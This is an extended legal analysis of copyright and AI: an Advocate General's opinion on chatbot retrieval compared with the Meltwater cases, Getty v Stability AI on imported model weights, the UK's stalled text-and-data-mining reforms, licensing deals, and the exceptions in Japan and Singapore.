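Szpunar returned to reuse on 19 November, in an opinion on Belgium's copyright law. The CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) explains that the press publishers' right does not apply when publishers post their own articles on an online service. If the service reuses an article the publisher has already put online, that is a separate act covered by the publisher's exclusive right. This supports his view of chatbots, although the Belgian case isn't about AI and the judges haven't ruled on it either.

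Under Szpunar's test, a chatbot may read an open article and pass on its facts without the publisher's consent. The publisher's refusal matters only if an effective technical measure enforces it or if the answer copies too much.

The effect of robots.txt on retrieval is less certain. The file is a request that a crawler can ignore without bypassing any barrier, so a provider could argue that it isn't an effective technical measure. A publisher would do better with a login or a system that blocks bots. KIberblick also reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to honour a common robots.txt signal against AI training, but the signal doesn't cover retrieval. A publisher's articles could therefore still appear in chatbot answers the day they are published, although the signal kept them out of future models.

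### Gemini and Meltwater, step by step

Kluwer Copyright Blog argues that looking up a page and summarising it isn't new, even if it seems so when a chatbot does it. According to Google, the chatbot uses the Google Search database. The table compares this kind of service with Meltwater's. The last column follows Szpunar's opinion, except for the index entry, which applies the law on stored copies from Infopaq and the 2019 directive.

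| Step | Meltwater | Chatbot with retrieval | Position in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Downloaded articles from about 162,000 news sites | Downloads pages in advance, or when a user asks | Infringes if the crawler bypasses a paywall or an effective block on scraping |
| Index | Kept a searchable index of the articles' words | Often uses a search engine's index | Lasts too long for the temporary-copy exception, so it needs Article 4 or permission |
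| Extract | Copied the headline, the opening and the words around a keyword | Puts text from the article into the model's input | Free if access was lawful and the answer only reports facts |
| Report | Sent the extracts by email and showed them on its website | Writes an answer, which may quote or paraphrase | Infringes if it recognisably copies expression and replaces the article |

The first two steps are nearly the same, and the courts in Meltwater did not rule on them separately. The services differ most at the third step. Meltwater's software extracted the text that became the client's report. A chatbot's extract goes to the model, and the user may never see any of it. In that respect it resembles Infopaq's text file, which the system could delete after searching it, while Meltwater's extracts resemble Infopaq's printout.

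Meltwater's reports would probably have had trouble with Szpunar's test, at least for short articles. Meltwater's excerpt of the 75-word pentathlon story contained nearly all of the first two sentences, and readers might not have clicked through for two more. With a 500-word article, Meltwater could have argued that readers would still need the rest after seeing 300 characters from the opening. The publishers would have replied that its American clients clicked through about 0.08% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether clients had learned enough from the excerpts or weren't interested.

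A chatbot could tell the same reader in a single new sentence that modern pentathlon had banned needles before the London Olympics. The reader might then have no more need of AP's story than Meltwater's clients did. But the sentence would need no licence under Szpunar's test, because it would contain only facts, and replacing an article isn't enough to infringe without copying its expression. A chatbot could therefore take more readers from a newspaper than Meltwater did while copying less from it.

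This is the opinion's main weakness from a publisher's point of view, though it follows from a sensible rule. Newspapers constantly report facts that other newspapers discovered. If the law stopped chatbots from doing the same, it would be difficult to explain why a rival editor, or a person writing to a friend, could still do it. The difference is the number of articles and readers, and neither copyright nor the press publishers' right was designed to take that into account.

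Meltwater also knew in advance what it would deliver, since its clients set up standing searches and most received reports every weekday. The person who asked about the dolphins had already heard of the article and named the site, which is less like media monitoring than like asking a colleague to read something and explain it. A chatbot that sent its users a news briefing each morning would be much closer to Meltwater, and its provider would find it harder to say that using articles wasn't part of its business model.

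### Can publishers say no to Google?

Szpunar defended his approach as a fair balance. He wrote that letting publishers block scraping and sue over recognisable answers "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need articles to answer questions about the news accurately. Schrepel, who writes about competition law, thinks this is the weakest part of the opinion.

His objection concerns what happens if the two sides can't agree. A publisher that blocks Google's bots risks losing its place in the search engine that brings it most of its readers, while Google can answer from another publisher's article. Szpunar had noted the risk of blocking the bots himself when he rejected the implied consent argument, but he did not take it into account when he described the publishers' position as strong.

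Schrepel counts 34 points in the opinion that make claims about the market, 18 of them without a source. He also criticises Szpunar for citing neither the five competition authorities that have examined dealings between Google and press publishers since 2020 nor the European Commission's investigation of the same conduct, which had begun eleven months earlier. He accepts that an unsourced claim can be true and that several of these claims are standard.

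The complaint about bargaining matters more than the complaint about sources, and it is persuasive when applied to Google. It has a precedent in Britain, where the newspapers charged Meltwater a fee but didn't want to challenge Google.

The objection is weaker for a chatbot provider that doesn't run a popular search engine, because a newspaper can block that provider's bots and lose little traffic. The provider might still find the facts on another site, so exclusive stories and specialist reporting would give a publisher more to bargain with than routine news.

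EU countries can partly address this through rules on negotiation. In May 2026 the EU court held that Italy's system, in which a regulator sets fair compensation if a publisher and a platform can't agree, is not necessarily contrary to EU law. In the Belgian case, Szpunar accepted that a country may provide supervised negotiations and make services disclose the information needed to work out payment. But publishers must be able to refuse the use or allow it for free, and both sides must be free not to sign. Such rules could help a publisher price a licence, but they wouldn't let it refuse retrieval without risking its place in search, and they can't create a fee for answers that use only facts anyone is free to use.

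### What the judges may decide

The European Copyright Society, a group of academics with no funding from interested parties, urged the court to be careful because the implications of the case could be far-reaching. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) accepted that the publisher had a plausible complaint, but called the reference problematic and "factually murky". The court was sitting as a Grand Chamber, its larger formation for important cases.

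Those concerns predate Szpunar's opinion, and he addressed some of them by treating the training questions as hypothetical. Few facts about retrieval have been established. He considered the request clear enough to answer and presumed that Gemini had used Like Company's articles, but the widely discussed example contains details that didn't come from the article. A test based on that example may not suit a chatbot that summarises accurately, or one that combines ten articles so that no publisher can recognise much of its own work.

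The judges have begun deliberating but haven't announced a date for their judgment. They don't have to follow Szpunar, and could still answer the training questions. If they adopt his approach, Like Company will need a stronger example than the one about dolphins, and the Budapest court will still have to decide whether any of Gemini's answers came too close to the publisher's articles.

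## Getty v Stability AI on models trained abroad

Getty Images v Stability AI did not settle whether a company may train AI on pictures from the web without a licence, though in 2025 the English High Court had looked likely to decide the question. Getty, which licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and other customers, accused Stability of taking millions of them from its websites to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Getty dropped the claim because it could not show that the training had happened in the UK, and copying done abroad doesn't infringe UK copyright.

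Stability is an English company, but it did its computing abroad. The training data came from LAION, the Hamburg non-profit that Robert Kneschke sued. Stability downloaded the images and stored them on a cluster of Amazon's computers, where graphics chips loaded them into memory for training. It admitted that they included at least some of Getty's pictures, and said that the training took place in the US.

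Getty dropped its training claim in June 2025, after its barristers had cross-examined Stability's witnesses and shortly before closing speeches. It also dropped its complaint about the pictures Stable Diffusion generated, because Stability had blocked the prompts behind the disputed examples. On 4 November, in the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith therefore ruled only on the remaining claims. In a short follow-up, the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she had the order record that Getty had abandoned the training claim, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided it.

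The law firm Sidley concluded that the case adds nothing new on how English copyright law applies to training, beyond a reminder that copyright owners must prove where the copying took place. That is fair about training, but the claim that survived was new.

### Importing an infringing copy

Getty still had a claim for secondary infringement, which covers people who deal in unlawful copies even if they didn't make them. Under sections 22 and 23 of the 1988 Act, a company infringes if it imports an "article" that is an "infringing copy" into the UK, or possesses or distributes one in the course of business, and knows or has reason to believe that it is an infringing copy.

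Under section 27(3), an article made abroad and imported into the UK is also an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. For example, a British wholesaler who knowingly imports pirate paperbacks infringes even if they were printed in a country where the author has no rights.

Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was in the same position as the paperbacks. The article was the model weights, which people in Britain could download from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Getty said that making the weights in Britain would have infringed because Stability needed copies of its pictures to make them. It accepted that the weights contained none of its pictures, but said this didn't matter.

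Stability first argued that an article has to be a physical object. Smith disagreed. The Act doesn't define the word, and people speak of a newspaper article or an article of faith. In 1988 electronic copies came on things like floppy disks and magnetic tape, so Parliament can't have chosen to leave out cloud storage, which didn't exist yet. English courts generally treat a statute as "always speaking", meaning they apply it to later technology if that fits the statute's purpose. Smith thought a rule limited to physical things would leave authors unprotected when people deal in electronic copies electronically.

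She also held that downloading a model into the UK would count as importing it, whether the developer or the user downloads it.

### The memory chip in Sony v Ball

Stability's second argument was that an infringing copy must itself be a copy. Both sides relied on the High Court's 2004 decision in *Kabushiki Kaisha Sony Computer Entertainment Inc v Ball & Ors* (*Sony v Ball*).

Gaynor David Ball sold the Messiah 2, a chip that, when fitted into a PlayStation 2, let it play unauthorised copies of games or games meant for other parts of the world. Part of Sony's claim depended on showing that Ball knew customers would use the chip to make "infringing copies". The chip didn't copy discs, so Sony relied on the copies the console made in its memory as it ran each game. Those copies lasted a small fraction of a second.

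Ball's barrister argued that anything so brief could not be an article. He accepted that a different type of chip would qualify even if someone erased the game within a second, but he couldn't say how long a copy had to last to count. Mr Justice Laddie rejected the argument, holding that a memory chip is always an article and is an infringing one for as long as it holds the copy.

Getty relied on a remark in the same passage that keeping the copy "is no part of the definition". Laddie said the moment of making was what counted. Getty argued that the AI model was an infringing copy from the moment Stability made it, since training and copying happened together.

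Smith read the passage differently. She reasoned that the memory chip qualified because it had briefly held a game, whereas the weights had never held a picture. She accepted that exposure to Getty's pictures had altered the weights, but held that section 27 requires the finished article to have been a copy, at least for a moment. On her reading, selling something that has never been a copy isn't secondary infringement, even if the process of making it involved infringement.

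The disagreement is about the word "making". Getty took making the weights to mean training them, which requires loading pictures into memory. Smith took it to mean producing the record that eventually reaches the UK, in this case a file of numbers, and saving that file doesn't copy any photographs.

On her reading, the Amazon graphics chips used for training were like the memory in Ball's customers' consoles. While they held Getty's pictures, they would have been infringing copies if they had been in Britain. But Stability imported the weights, not the chips.

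### What the evidence showed about the weights

Stability's claim that the model stored no pictures had good support. An expert witness, Professor Brox, said the LAION-5B dataset was around 220 terabytes and the weights file for the early versions of Stable Diffusion was 3.44 gigabytes. The weights file was therefore less than one byte for each of the dataset's 5.85 billion pictures.

This rules out a model that stores all its training images, but not one that stores a few. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of some training images. But Getty had no evidence that the model had memorised any of Getty's pictures, and didn't allege that it had.

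The finding rests on Getty's concessions, and it would not stop a newspaper from suing over a model that outputs its articles, as GEMA did over song lyrics in Munich.

### Working copies on Getty's reading

*Sony v Ball* is consistent with the Meltwater rulings, which excused the short-lived copies that readers make, because they concern different steps. Laddie applied section 17 of the Act, under which a transient copy is still a copy. Section 28A, the temporary-copy exception, then excuses some transient copies. It would have done little to help someone playing a pirated game, since the court in *Filmspeler* later denied the exception to people who knowingly stream pirated films.

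The temporary copies exception could become important if the courts accept Getty's reading of section 27. The test is whether making the article in the UK would have infringed copyright, and exempt copying doesn't infringe. A developer that streamed each picture through memory and then discarded it could therefore argue, if its working copies met the five conditions, that its model isn't an infringing copy even on that reading. Stability couldn't easily argue this, because it stored the pictures before it trained on them.

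Getty's reading would require an English judge to decide whether training done in, say, Virginia would have been lawful in London. That would bring back the question Getty had to abandon at trial, but only for models brought into the UK.

### The Court of Appeal hearing

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. She called the meaning of "infringing copy" a point on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", and said no court had considered how it applies to an AI model. The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026.

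Popple and Acton (2026), lawyers at Taylor Wessing, set out Getty's grounds. The main one is that section 27 has its own definition of an infringing copy, which does not say that the article must be a copy. Getty says Smith was wrong to take that requirement from section 17, which explains what copying means. It says she misapplied *Sony v Ball* and a pensions case in which the judge used the ordinary meaning of a defined phrase to help interpret its definition. It also says she concentrated on the finished model and ignored its development, and gave too little weight to the purpose of the import rules.

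The first ground is better than it may sound, because section 27(3) refers only to the making of the article, and Parliament could easily have added that the article must reproduce the work. Smith answers that the drafters didn't need to add this because they were defining a kind of copy.

Popple and Acton expected Stability to argue again that an article must be physical, and thought the Court of Appeal might well agree. If it did, Getty would lose for a different reason, one that would hurt copyright owners more. For example, someone who supplied pirated e-books to British customers as downloads would fall outside the import rules, though the copyright owner could still sue over any copying done in the UK.

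The BPI, which represents British record companies, intervened in the appeal on offshore training. Its members have a similar problem with music generators, but winning on this point would help them only against developers who let people download their models. Getty accepted at trial that users of DreamStudio, Stability's web service, never received a copy of the model, because the service ran on servers outside the UK. Smith said that secondary infringement could not apply to such a service, however she interpreted the Act.

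The appeal therefore can't cover the big commercial chatbots, whose operators keep the weights on their own servers. It also can't decide whether training in the UK needs a licence, or whether weights can store copies, because Getty didn't argue at trial that Stability's weights do. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* makes the general point in its title.

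If the judges accept Getty's reading, Stability has few defences left on the facts. Smith found that there had been many UK downloads, perhaps millions. She also found that Stability knew its training data included pictures with Getty's watermark and that their owners had not consented. In a chat from June 2022, staff including the founder, Emad Mostaque, discussed removing watermarks from the dataset. An email from February 2023 contained a complaint that every model Stability had in development was unreleasable, partly because of copyright.

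No judgment appeared to have been published by early December 2026. Popple and Acton had expected one within a month or two of the hearing, which would put it around the new year.

### Copying in one country and selling in another

Under the High Court's ruling, which stands for now, a developer can download British newspapers onto servers in California, train a model there and offer it in London. UK law doesn't cover the fetch copies, stored copies or working copies, because none of them is in the UK, and it doesn't treat the weights as an infringing copy unless they have held protected text. Briffa's *Practical issues flowing from Getty Images v Stability AI* describes this as reassuring for developers and difficult for copyright owners.

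Copying abroad avoids UK copyright law only if the copies stay abroad. Meltwater would have gained little by moving its crawlers overseas, because it delivered extracts to clients in Britain, who made their own copies when they received them. A chatbot has the same problem if it shows British users whole paragraphs of an article, but not if it only reports facts. A model trained on articles also avoids the problem if it repeats none of them.

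Training abroad also isn't free of copyright law, as Anthropic's settlement over pirated books shows. Getty is still pursuing a parallel case against Stability in the US, as Tobitt reported in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (2025). It plans to use the English court's findings of fact in that case, according to Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry*. But the developer has the advantage of choosing the country, and owners in Britain then have to sue under that country's law. At least two judges in California have found training to be fair use. EU law may have the same gap, a question that Advocate General Szpunar treated as hypothetical.

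A similar argument came up in Sony v Ball. Ball claimed to export about 90% of his chips, and the copies that foreign customers made in their consoles didn't infringe UK copyright. Sony's barrister said this would let a trader drive "a coach and horses" through the law by selling only abroad. Mr Justice Laddie replied that he couldn't ignore the section's wording. Parliament had since amended the rules on such devices, and he thought the changes had largely filled any gap. In Getty, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith quoted an old dictum that courts "cannot fill gaps" in a statute. Getty's barrister, Lindsay Lane, failed to persuade her that Parliament would have wanted to stop people from copying abroad and importing the results.

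### Should the law close the route?

Lane's argument has some force as policy. British law has long accepted that the wholesaler with the foreign paperbacks can't defend himself by saying that the printing was legal where it happened. It is hard to see why authors should have less protection when a developer uses their books to build something much more valuable than a paperback.

The gap also disadvantages developers who train their models in the UK. If two companies sell the same kind of model to the same customers, only the one that trained in the UK has to worry about UK copyright in its training data. Stability, a British company, avoided a ruling on its training because the computers were outside the UK.

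Owners also have trouble proving where a model was trained, because they usually can't see this for themselves. Getty made its formal complaint in January 2023 and abandoned the training claim more than two years later, after hearing the evidence. It then urged governments to adopt stronger transparency rules. Those rules would spare owners from bringing hopeless claims, but they wouldn't give owners a UK claim over training done abroad.

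The best argument against Getty's reading is that it would apply to far more than AI. Popple and Acton point out that an article might become an infringing copy because someone used an unlicensed work anywhere in the process of producing it. Accolade, for example, printed out Sega's code to learn how to make compatible games, but its finished games contained almost none of that code. On Getty's reading, a shop that imported those games into Britain could still infringe if making the printouts in Britain would have been unlawful and the shop had reason to know about the printouts.

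British users of a model would be exposed to liability too. A design studio that runs a downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion possesses it in the course of business, which is an act that section 23 covers. After the publicity about this case, the studio might struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect infringement.

Getty's reading would also favour the wrong companies. Developers that publish their weights for download would face liability in the UK, while those that keep their models on foreign servers would not, even if both had trained on the same photographs. Some developers would presumably stop offering downloads to British users. World IP Review reported during the trial that a ruling could restrict what UK users are offered.

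Another objection is that Britain would be overriding other countries' decisions about what their own companies may do. This objection is weaker, because section 27(3) already applies British standards to foreign printers. It is stronger for a model that contains no copy, because the only wrong is then the copying done abroad.

Parliament could avoid most of these problems by writing a rule specifically for AI models, which could cover hosted services as well as downloads without affecting Accolade's games. It would still have to decide which country's law determines whether the training was acceptable. If it chose British law, a developer would need to clear its entire training set under that law before serving any customers in Britain. The less the British market mattered to a developer, the more tempted it would be to leave.

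## UK legislation on copying for AI

A company that trains a commercial AI model on computers in the UK works under two copyright exceptions, introduced in 2003 and 2014, that were not written with chatbots in mind. Successive governments have proposed a wider exception since 2022, but each has backed away from it.

### What the 1988 Act allows

The temporary-copy exception, section 28A, can cover some working copies but not a stored dataset. It also doesn't cover computer programs or databases, so a developer training on other people's source code can't rely on it, even if the code only passes through memory.

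Section 29A is the UK's mining exception. Under the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* (1988), a person with lawful access to a work may copy it for "computational analysis", on these conditions:

- The sole purpose is research for a non-commercial purpose.
- The copy carries an acknowledgement of the source, unless that is impossible.
- Nobody passes the copy to another person or uses it for anything else without the owner's permission.

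Copyright owners can't opt out of the text and data mining exception, and a contract term that forbids the copying is unenforceable. The exception isn't limited to universities, unlike the EU's research exception. So a PhD student may mine ten years of a newspaper through the library's subscription, even if the newspaper's terms forbid it, but may not give the copies to a friend's start-up. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* warns its researchers that the exception excludes mining for any directly or indirectly profit-making purpose.

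The law is less clear when a university trains a model under section 29A and later sells it. The publisher RELX asked the government for guidance stating that the seller would then need licences. The section restricts what people do with the copies, and on the High Court's reasoning in Getty, weights that have never held the text aren't a copy. A university that did train the model for research might therefore comply with the section's wording, but a court would presumably examine closely whether research had ever been the sole purpose.

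Commercial training fits neither exception if the developer stores the text, and fair dealing doesn't help because training isn't one of the purposes it covers. In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK Government takes the position that anyone who copies protected works in the UK to develop a model needs a licence unless a specific exception applies, and it takes the same view of retrieval. Under EU law, a chatbot operator can fall back on the general mining exception, but an operator that fetches pages onto British servers can only rely on section 28A or argue that the website's owner implied permission.

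No English court has confirmed any of this for training, because Getty dropped that part of its claim. A developer that streams articles without saving them could still rely on section 28A. The British Copyright Council told the government that the exception clearly can't replace licences for commercial crawling and for storing works in databases. The Council is right about storage, but its argument doesn't cover developers that store nothing.

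Small firms are the most exposed to these rules. In its impact assessment, the government said it knew of no frontier model training in UK data centres, and the large developers told it that they train abroad, usually in the US. British start-ups more often fine-tune a finished foreign model, training it further on a smaller, specialised set of texts. They tend to do that in the UK, where UK law applies to the copies.

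### EU rulings after Brexit

In the UK, judgments the EU court gave before the end of 2020 are now "assimilated" case law, which the High Court has to follow. They include its rulings on temporary copies in both Infopaq cases, the Premier League case, the 2014 Meltwater case and *Filmspeler*. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court may depart from them, but they apply the same cautious test that the Supreme Court uses before it overrules itself. In 2021 the radio service TuneIn, which record companies were suing, asked the Court of Appeal to abandon the EU's case law on links, and the court declined.

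The rule that readers need no licence to browse is even more secure, because the UK Supreme Court reached that conclusion itself in 2013. Lower courts would have to follow that decision even if the EU ruling no longer applied.

EU court judgments from 2021 onwards don't bind British courts, but British courts may take them into account if they are relevant. An English judge could therefore disagree with the EU court's eventual ruling in *Like Company v Google*. Much of that ruling won't apply in the UK anyway, because the UK never implemented the EU's 2019 copyright directive.

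Parliament has more freedom than the courts to permit copying for AI. Stevens & Bolton's *Fair dealing v fair use* notes that businesses could rely on the UK's research exception until October 2003, when the UK limited it to non-commercial research to comply with the EU's 2001 directive. Parliament could now remove that limit, though the three-step test in the Berne Convention would still restrict how broad the exception could be.

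### The 2022 proposal and the 2024 consultation

The government announced in June 2022 that it would let anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, with no opt-out for copyright owners (Kluwer Copyright Blog, *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception*, 2022). Owners' main protection would have been to charge for access, which is little use to a newspaper whose site is free to read.

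Musicians, publishers and other rights holders objected, and in February 2023 the science minister, George Freeman, told MPs that the proposal would not go ahead. The government then tried to get AI companies and copyright owners to agree on a voluntary code, but gave up a year later. Bristows' *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (July 2023) described the UK as being at a "competitive disadvantage" in text and data mining.

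A new government tried again, opening a ten-week consultation on 17 December 2024. This time the government preferred an exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's Article 4. The consultation received 11,520 responses.

| Option | What it meant | Support | Government's position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law alone | 10% | In force for now |
| 1 | Require licences in all cases, with stronger enforcement | 81% | No change to the exceptions; look at transparency first |
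| 2 | A broad mining exception without an opt-out | Lowest of the four | Not taking it forward "at this time" |
| 3 | A mining exception with an opt-out and transparency rules | 3% | No longer preferred |

Most respondents came from the creative industries, and many sent template answers written by campaigns, so the percentages don't measure public opinion. But many of the companies that the preferred option was supposed to attract didn't support it either.

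Creators argued that opting out would be hopeless for anyone whose work appears on hundreds of sites they don't control. Several developers feared that opting out would become so easy that too few works would be left to train on. OpenAI objected that it would have to check for new opt-outs before every training run and then remove works and retrain.

These predictions can't both be right, and the UK Government admitted it couldn't tell which was more likely. If few copyright owners opt out, the exception amounts to option 2. If most do, a developer in Britain still needs licences for the works it most wants. Either way, the developer can train in the US instead, which is why the Startup Coalition said opting out in Britain wouldn't keep British data out of AI models.

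### The dispute over the Data (Use and Access) Act

While the consultation was open, peers began trying to add AI copyright rules to an unrelated bill on data. The House of Lords voted repeatedly in 2025 for amendments from Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, that would have made AI companies disclose which works they had used. Other amendments would have applied British copyright rules to models trained overseas, closing the gap that later led to Getty's defeat. Elton John and Paul McCartney were among the best-known critics of the government's position, as the MP Caroline Dinenage recalled in ALCS's *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026).

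The House of Commons rejected the amendments each time. The bill passed without them on 19 June 2025, and the government instead accepted a duty to report back. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (Fairhurst, 2026) traces this compromise to the dispute over transparency. Part 7 of the Act, *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, gave ministers nine months to publish a report on the four options and any alternatives. The Act also required an economic assessment.

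Ministers published both on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed.

### What the government concluded

The government gave up its preferred option without choosing another. It proposed to collect more evidence, leave licensing to the market and work with industry on best practice for disclosing training data. It decided not to extend copyright to models trained abroad, because their developers might delay releases in Britain or withdraw. It left the courts to settle the law on imported models in Getty.

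A narrower exception for science and research, perhaps including commercial research, seems to have the best prospects. It could let a company mine papers it has paid for to look for new drugs, while excluding models that write competing articles or songs. The UK Government thought it was unlikely to cover chatbots' summaries of news. The exception would deal with the oddest result of section 29A, that a drug company may need a second permission to analyse by computer what its scientists are already entitled to read. It would not help developers of general-purpose models.

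The impact assessment put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option, and people on both sides can misuse the large figures it does contain. The creative industries produced £146 billion of value in 2024 and the AI sector about £12 billion, but £62 billion of the creative total comes from software and computer services, including AI firms. The estimate that AI could add £55 billion to £140 billion to the economy in 2030 covers the effect of businesses adopting AI, which British businesses can do with models trained abroad, and not the effect of changing copyright law.

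### What has happened since March 2026

In a statement on the day of the report, which appears as UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), the government promised four pieces of work:

- a consultation in the summer on digital replicas, meaning AI copies of someone's voice or likeness
- a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn
- a review of the tools that creators can use to control their work online, including best practice on disclosing training data
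- a working group on how smaller creators can license their work

None of this changes what a developer may copy. On 15 May the government told a House of Lords committee that it had no current plans to amend copyright legislation, according to Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*. In July, publishers tried to use Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement to change ministers' minds, as reported in *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row* (Koopman, 2026). The settlement is an awkward precedent for the publishers because it covered pirated copies, and the American judge had allowed the training.

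That summer Britain also got its first Cabinet-level AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. World IP Review reported the appointment under the headline *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*. In August the government answered a petition for compulsory disclosure of training data after it passed 10,000 signatures. The government told Phelan, in *Protect creators' rights*, that the review was continuing and that it would change copyright law only if it was confident the changes were workable.

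On 13 October 2026, Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to the creative industries minister to ask which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright. Her letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), also asked when the review of creators' tools would appear and when the consultation on digital replicas would start, as it had not begun by the end of the summer. She asked for answers by 30 October. In November the government published *A quick guide to protecting your creative work* (DCMS, 2026), which advises self-employed creatives on their existing rights.

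### Licences for training and for news

Most licences so far are private deals between one large owner and one AI company. The UK Government cites research from the University of Glasgow's copyright centre, CREATe, which found that news publishers accounted for 68% of the deals announced between March 2023 and February 2025. The reported prices vary enormously:

| Deal | Reported price |
|---|---|
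| OpenAI and News Corp | About £40 million a year |
| Smaller news publishers | About £4 million a year |
| Taylor & Francis, academic publisher | At least $10 million |
| HarperCollins, for books whose authors agree | $5,000 a title, split equally with the author |

In many of these deals, developers pay for access to text they couldn't otherwise get, such as archives and paywalled articles, so the deals are weak evidence of what anyone would pay to train on a page that is free to read. Owners have more bargaining power when they block crawlers effectively, as Reddit did before it signed with Google and OpenAI.

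Individual writers and small publishers have trouble getting AI companies to negotiate. A collective licence would help them, because one organisation signs for thousands of owners and shares out the money. In March 2026 the UK had no such licence for training generative AI, apart from Merlin's deals with music generators on behalf of independent record labels. The Copyright Licensing Agency, which sells photocopying and scanning licences to schools and businesses, was developing one for text with two bodies that represent publishers and authors. The government gave no price for it, and Dinenage still described the market as "emerging" in her October letter.

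Britain also allows extended collective licensing, the fallback that the US Copyright Office suggested, in which a collecting society can license the works of non-members too. The society needs the government's approval, which none currently has, and owners can opt out. This kind of licensing would matter for AI because a licence that covers only one society's members is of little use to a developer that copies millions of websites.

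For news, the obvious candidate is the NLA, now called NLA Media Access. It expected to earn at most £1.5 million a year from the Meltwater terms, a small fraction of what OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp, although that deal also covers papers outside Britain.

A training licence would come close to Lord Sumption's preference for one large fee that the service pays, but the fee would be hard to set because nobody can say how much one article contributed to a model. In Meltwater's case, the Copyright Tribunal could count the company's clients and the links it sent them. Retrieval is easier to price than training because the operator can record each page it fetches, so a news licence like Meltwater's would suit retrieval much better.

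Meltwater also had less choice than an AI company, because its clients were in Britain. An AI company could challenge the Copyright Licensing Agency's terms at the Tribunal, as Meltwater did with the NLA's, but if it trains its model in Virginia, it can decline the licence.

India has proposed a mandatory version of the single fee. Developers could train on any lawfully accessible work, owners couldn't opt out, and a government-appointed committee would set the rate developers paid once they made money from the model. The British government thought it would be hard to find a rate everyone considered fair, and both sides mostly told it to stay out of licensing.

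### Japan and Singapore

Japan and Singapore allow copying for AI training without requiring a fee or giving copyright owners a formal opt-out. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets people use a work if their purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or sentiments it expresses or to let others enjoy them. Loading an article into memory to adjust a model's weights generally qualifies, since nobody is reading it. The use must also not unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

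The Japanese exception is narrower than its reputation suggests. According to the UK Government's summary of official Japanese guidance, it doesn't cover generating material similar to protected works, including through retrieval, or copying a dataset that its owner sells for analysis. Nor does it cover material behind technical restrictions, which, according to the summary, include robots.txt. If that is right, a Japanese newspaper can use robots.txt to keep its articles out of training, as a German one would, even though the Japanese statute doesn't mention opting out.

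Singapore's exception, section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021, leaves owners with less control. It covers copying for "computational data analysis", which expressly includes using works as examples to improve a computer program, and applies to both commercial and non-commercial use. Contract terms can't exclude it. The developer needs lawful access and may share its copies only for verifying the results or for joint research. A developer that unknowingly copies from an unlawful source can still qualify, so the exception would protect a general crawl that picks up pirated reposts.

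The British government used Singapore's law as its model when it assessed option 2. Newspapers in Singapore can't reserve their rights with a line of code or a clause in their terms of use, so those that want to be paid for training have to keep their articles behind a paywall. Singapore's exception lets developers copy articles for analysis but not show the copies to the public, so it doesn't cover an AI answer that reproduces an article.
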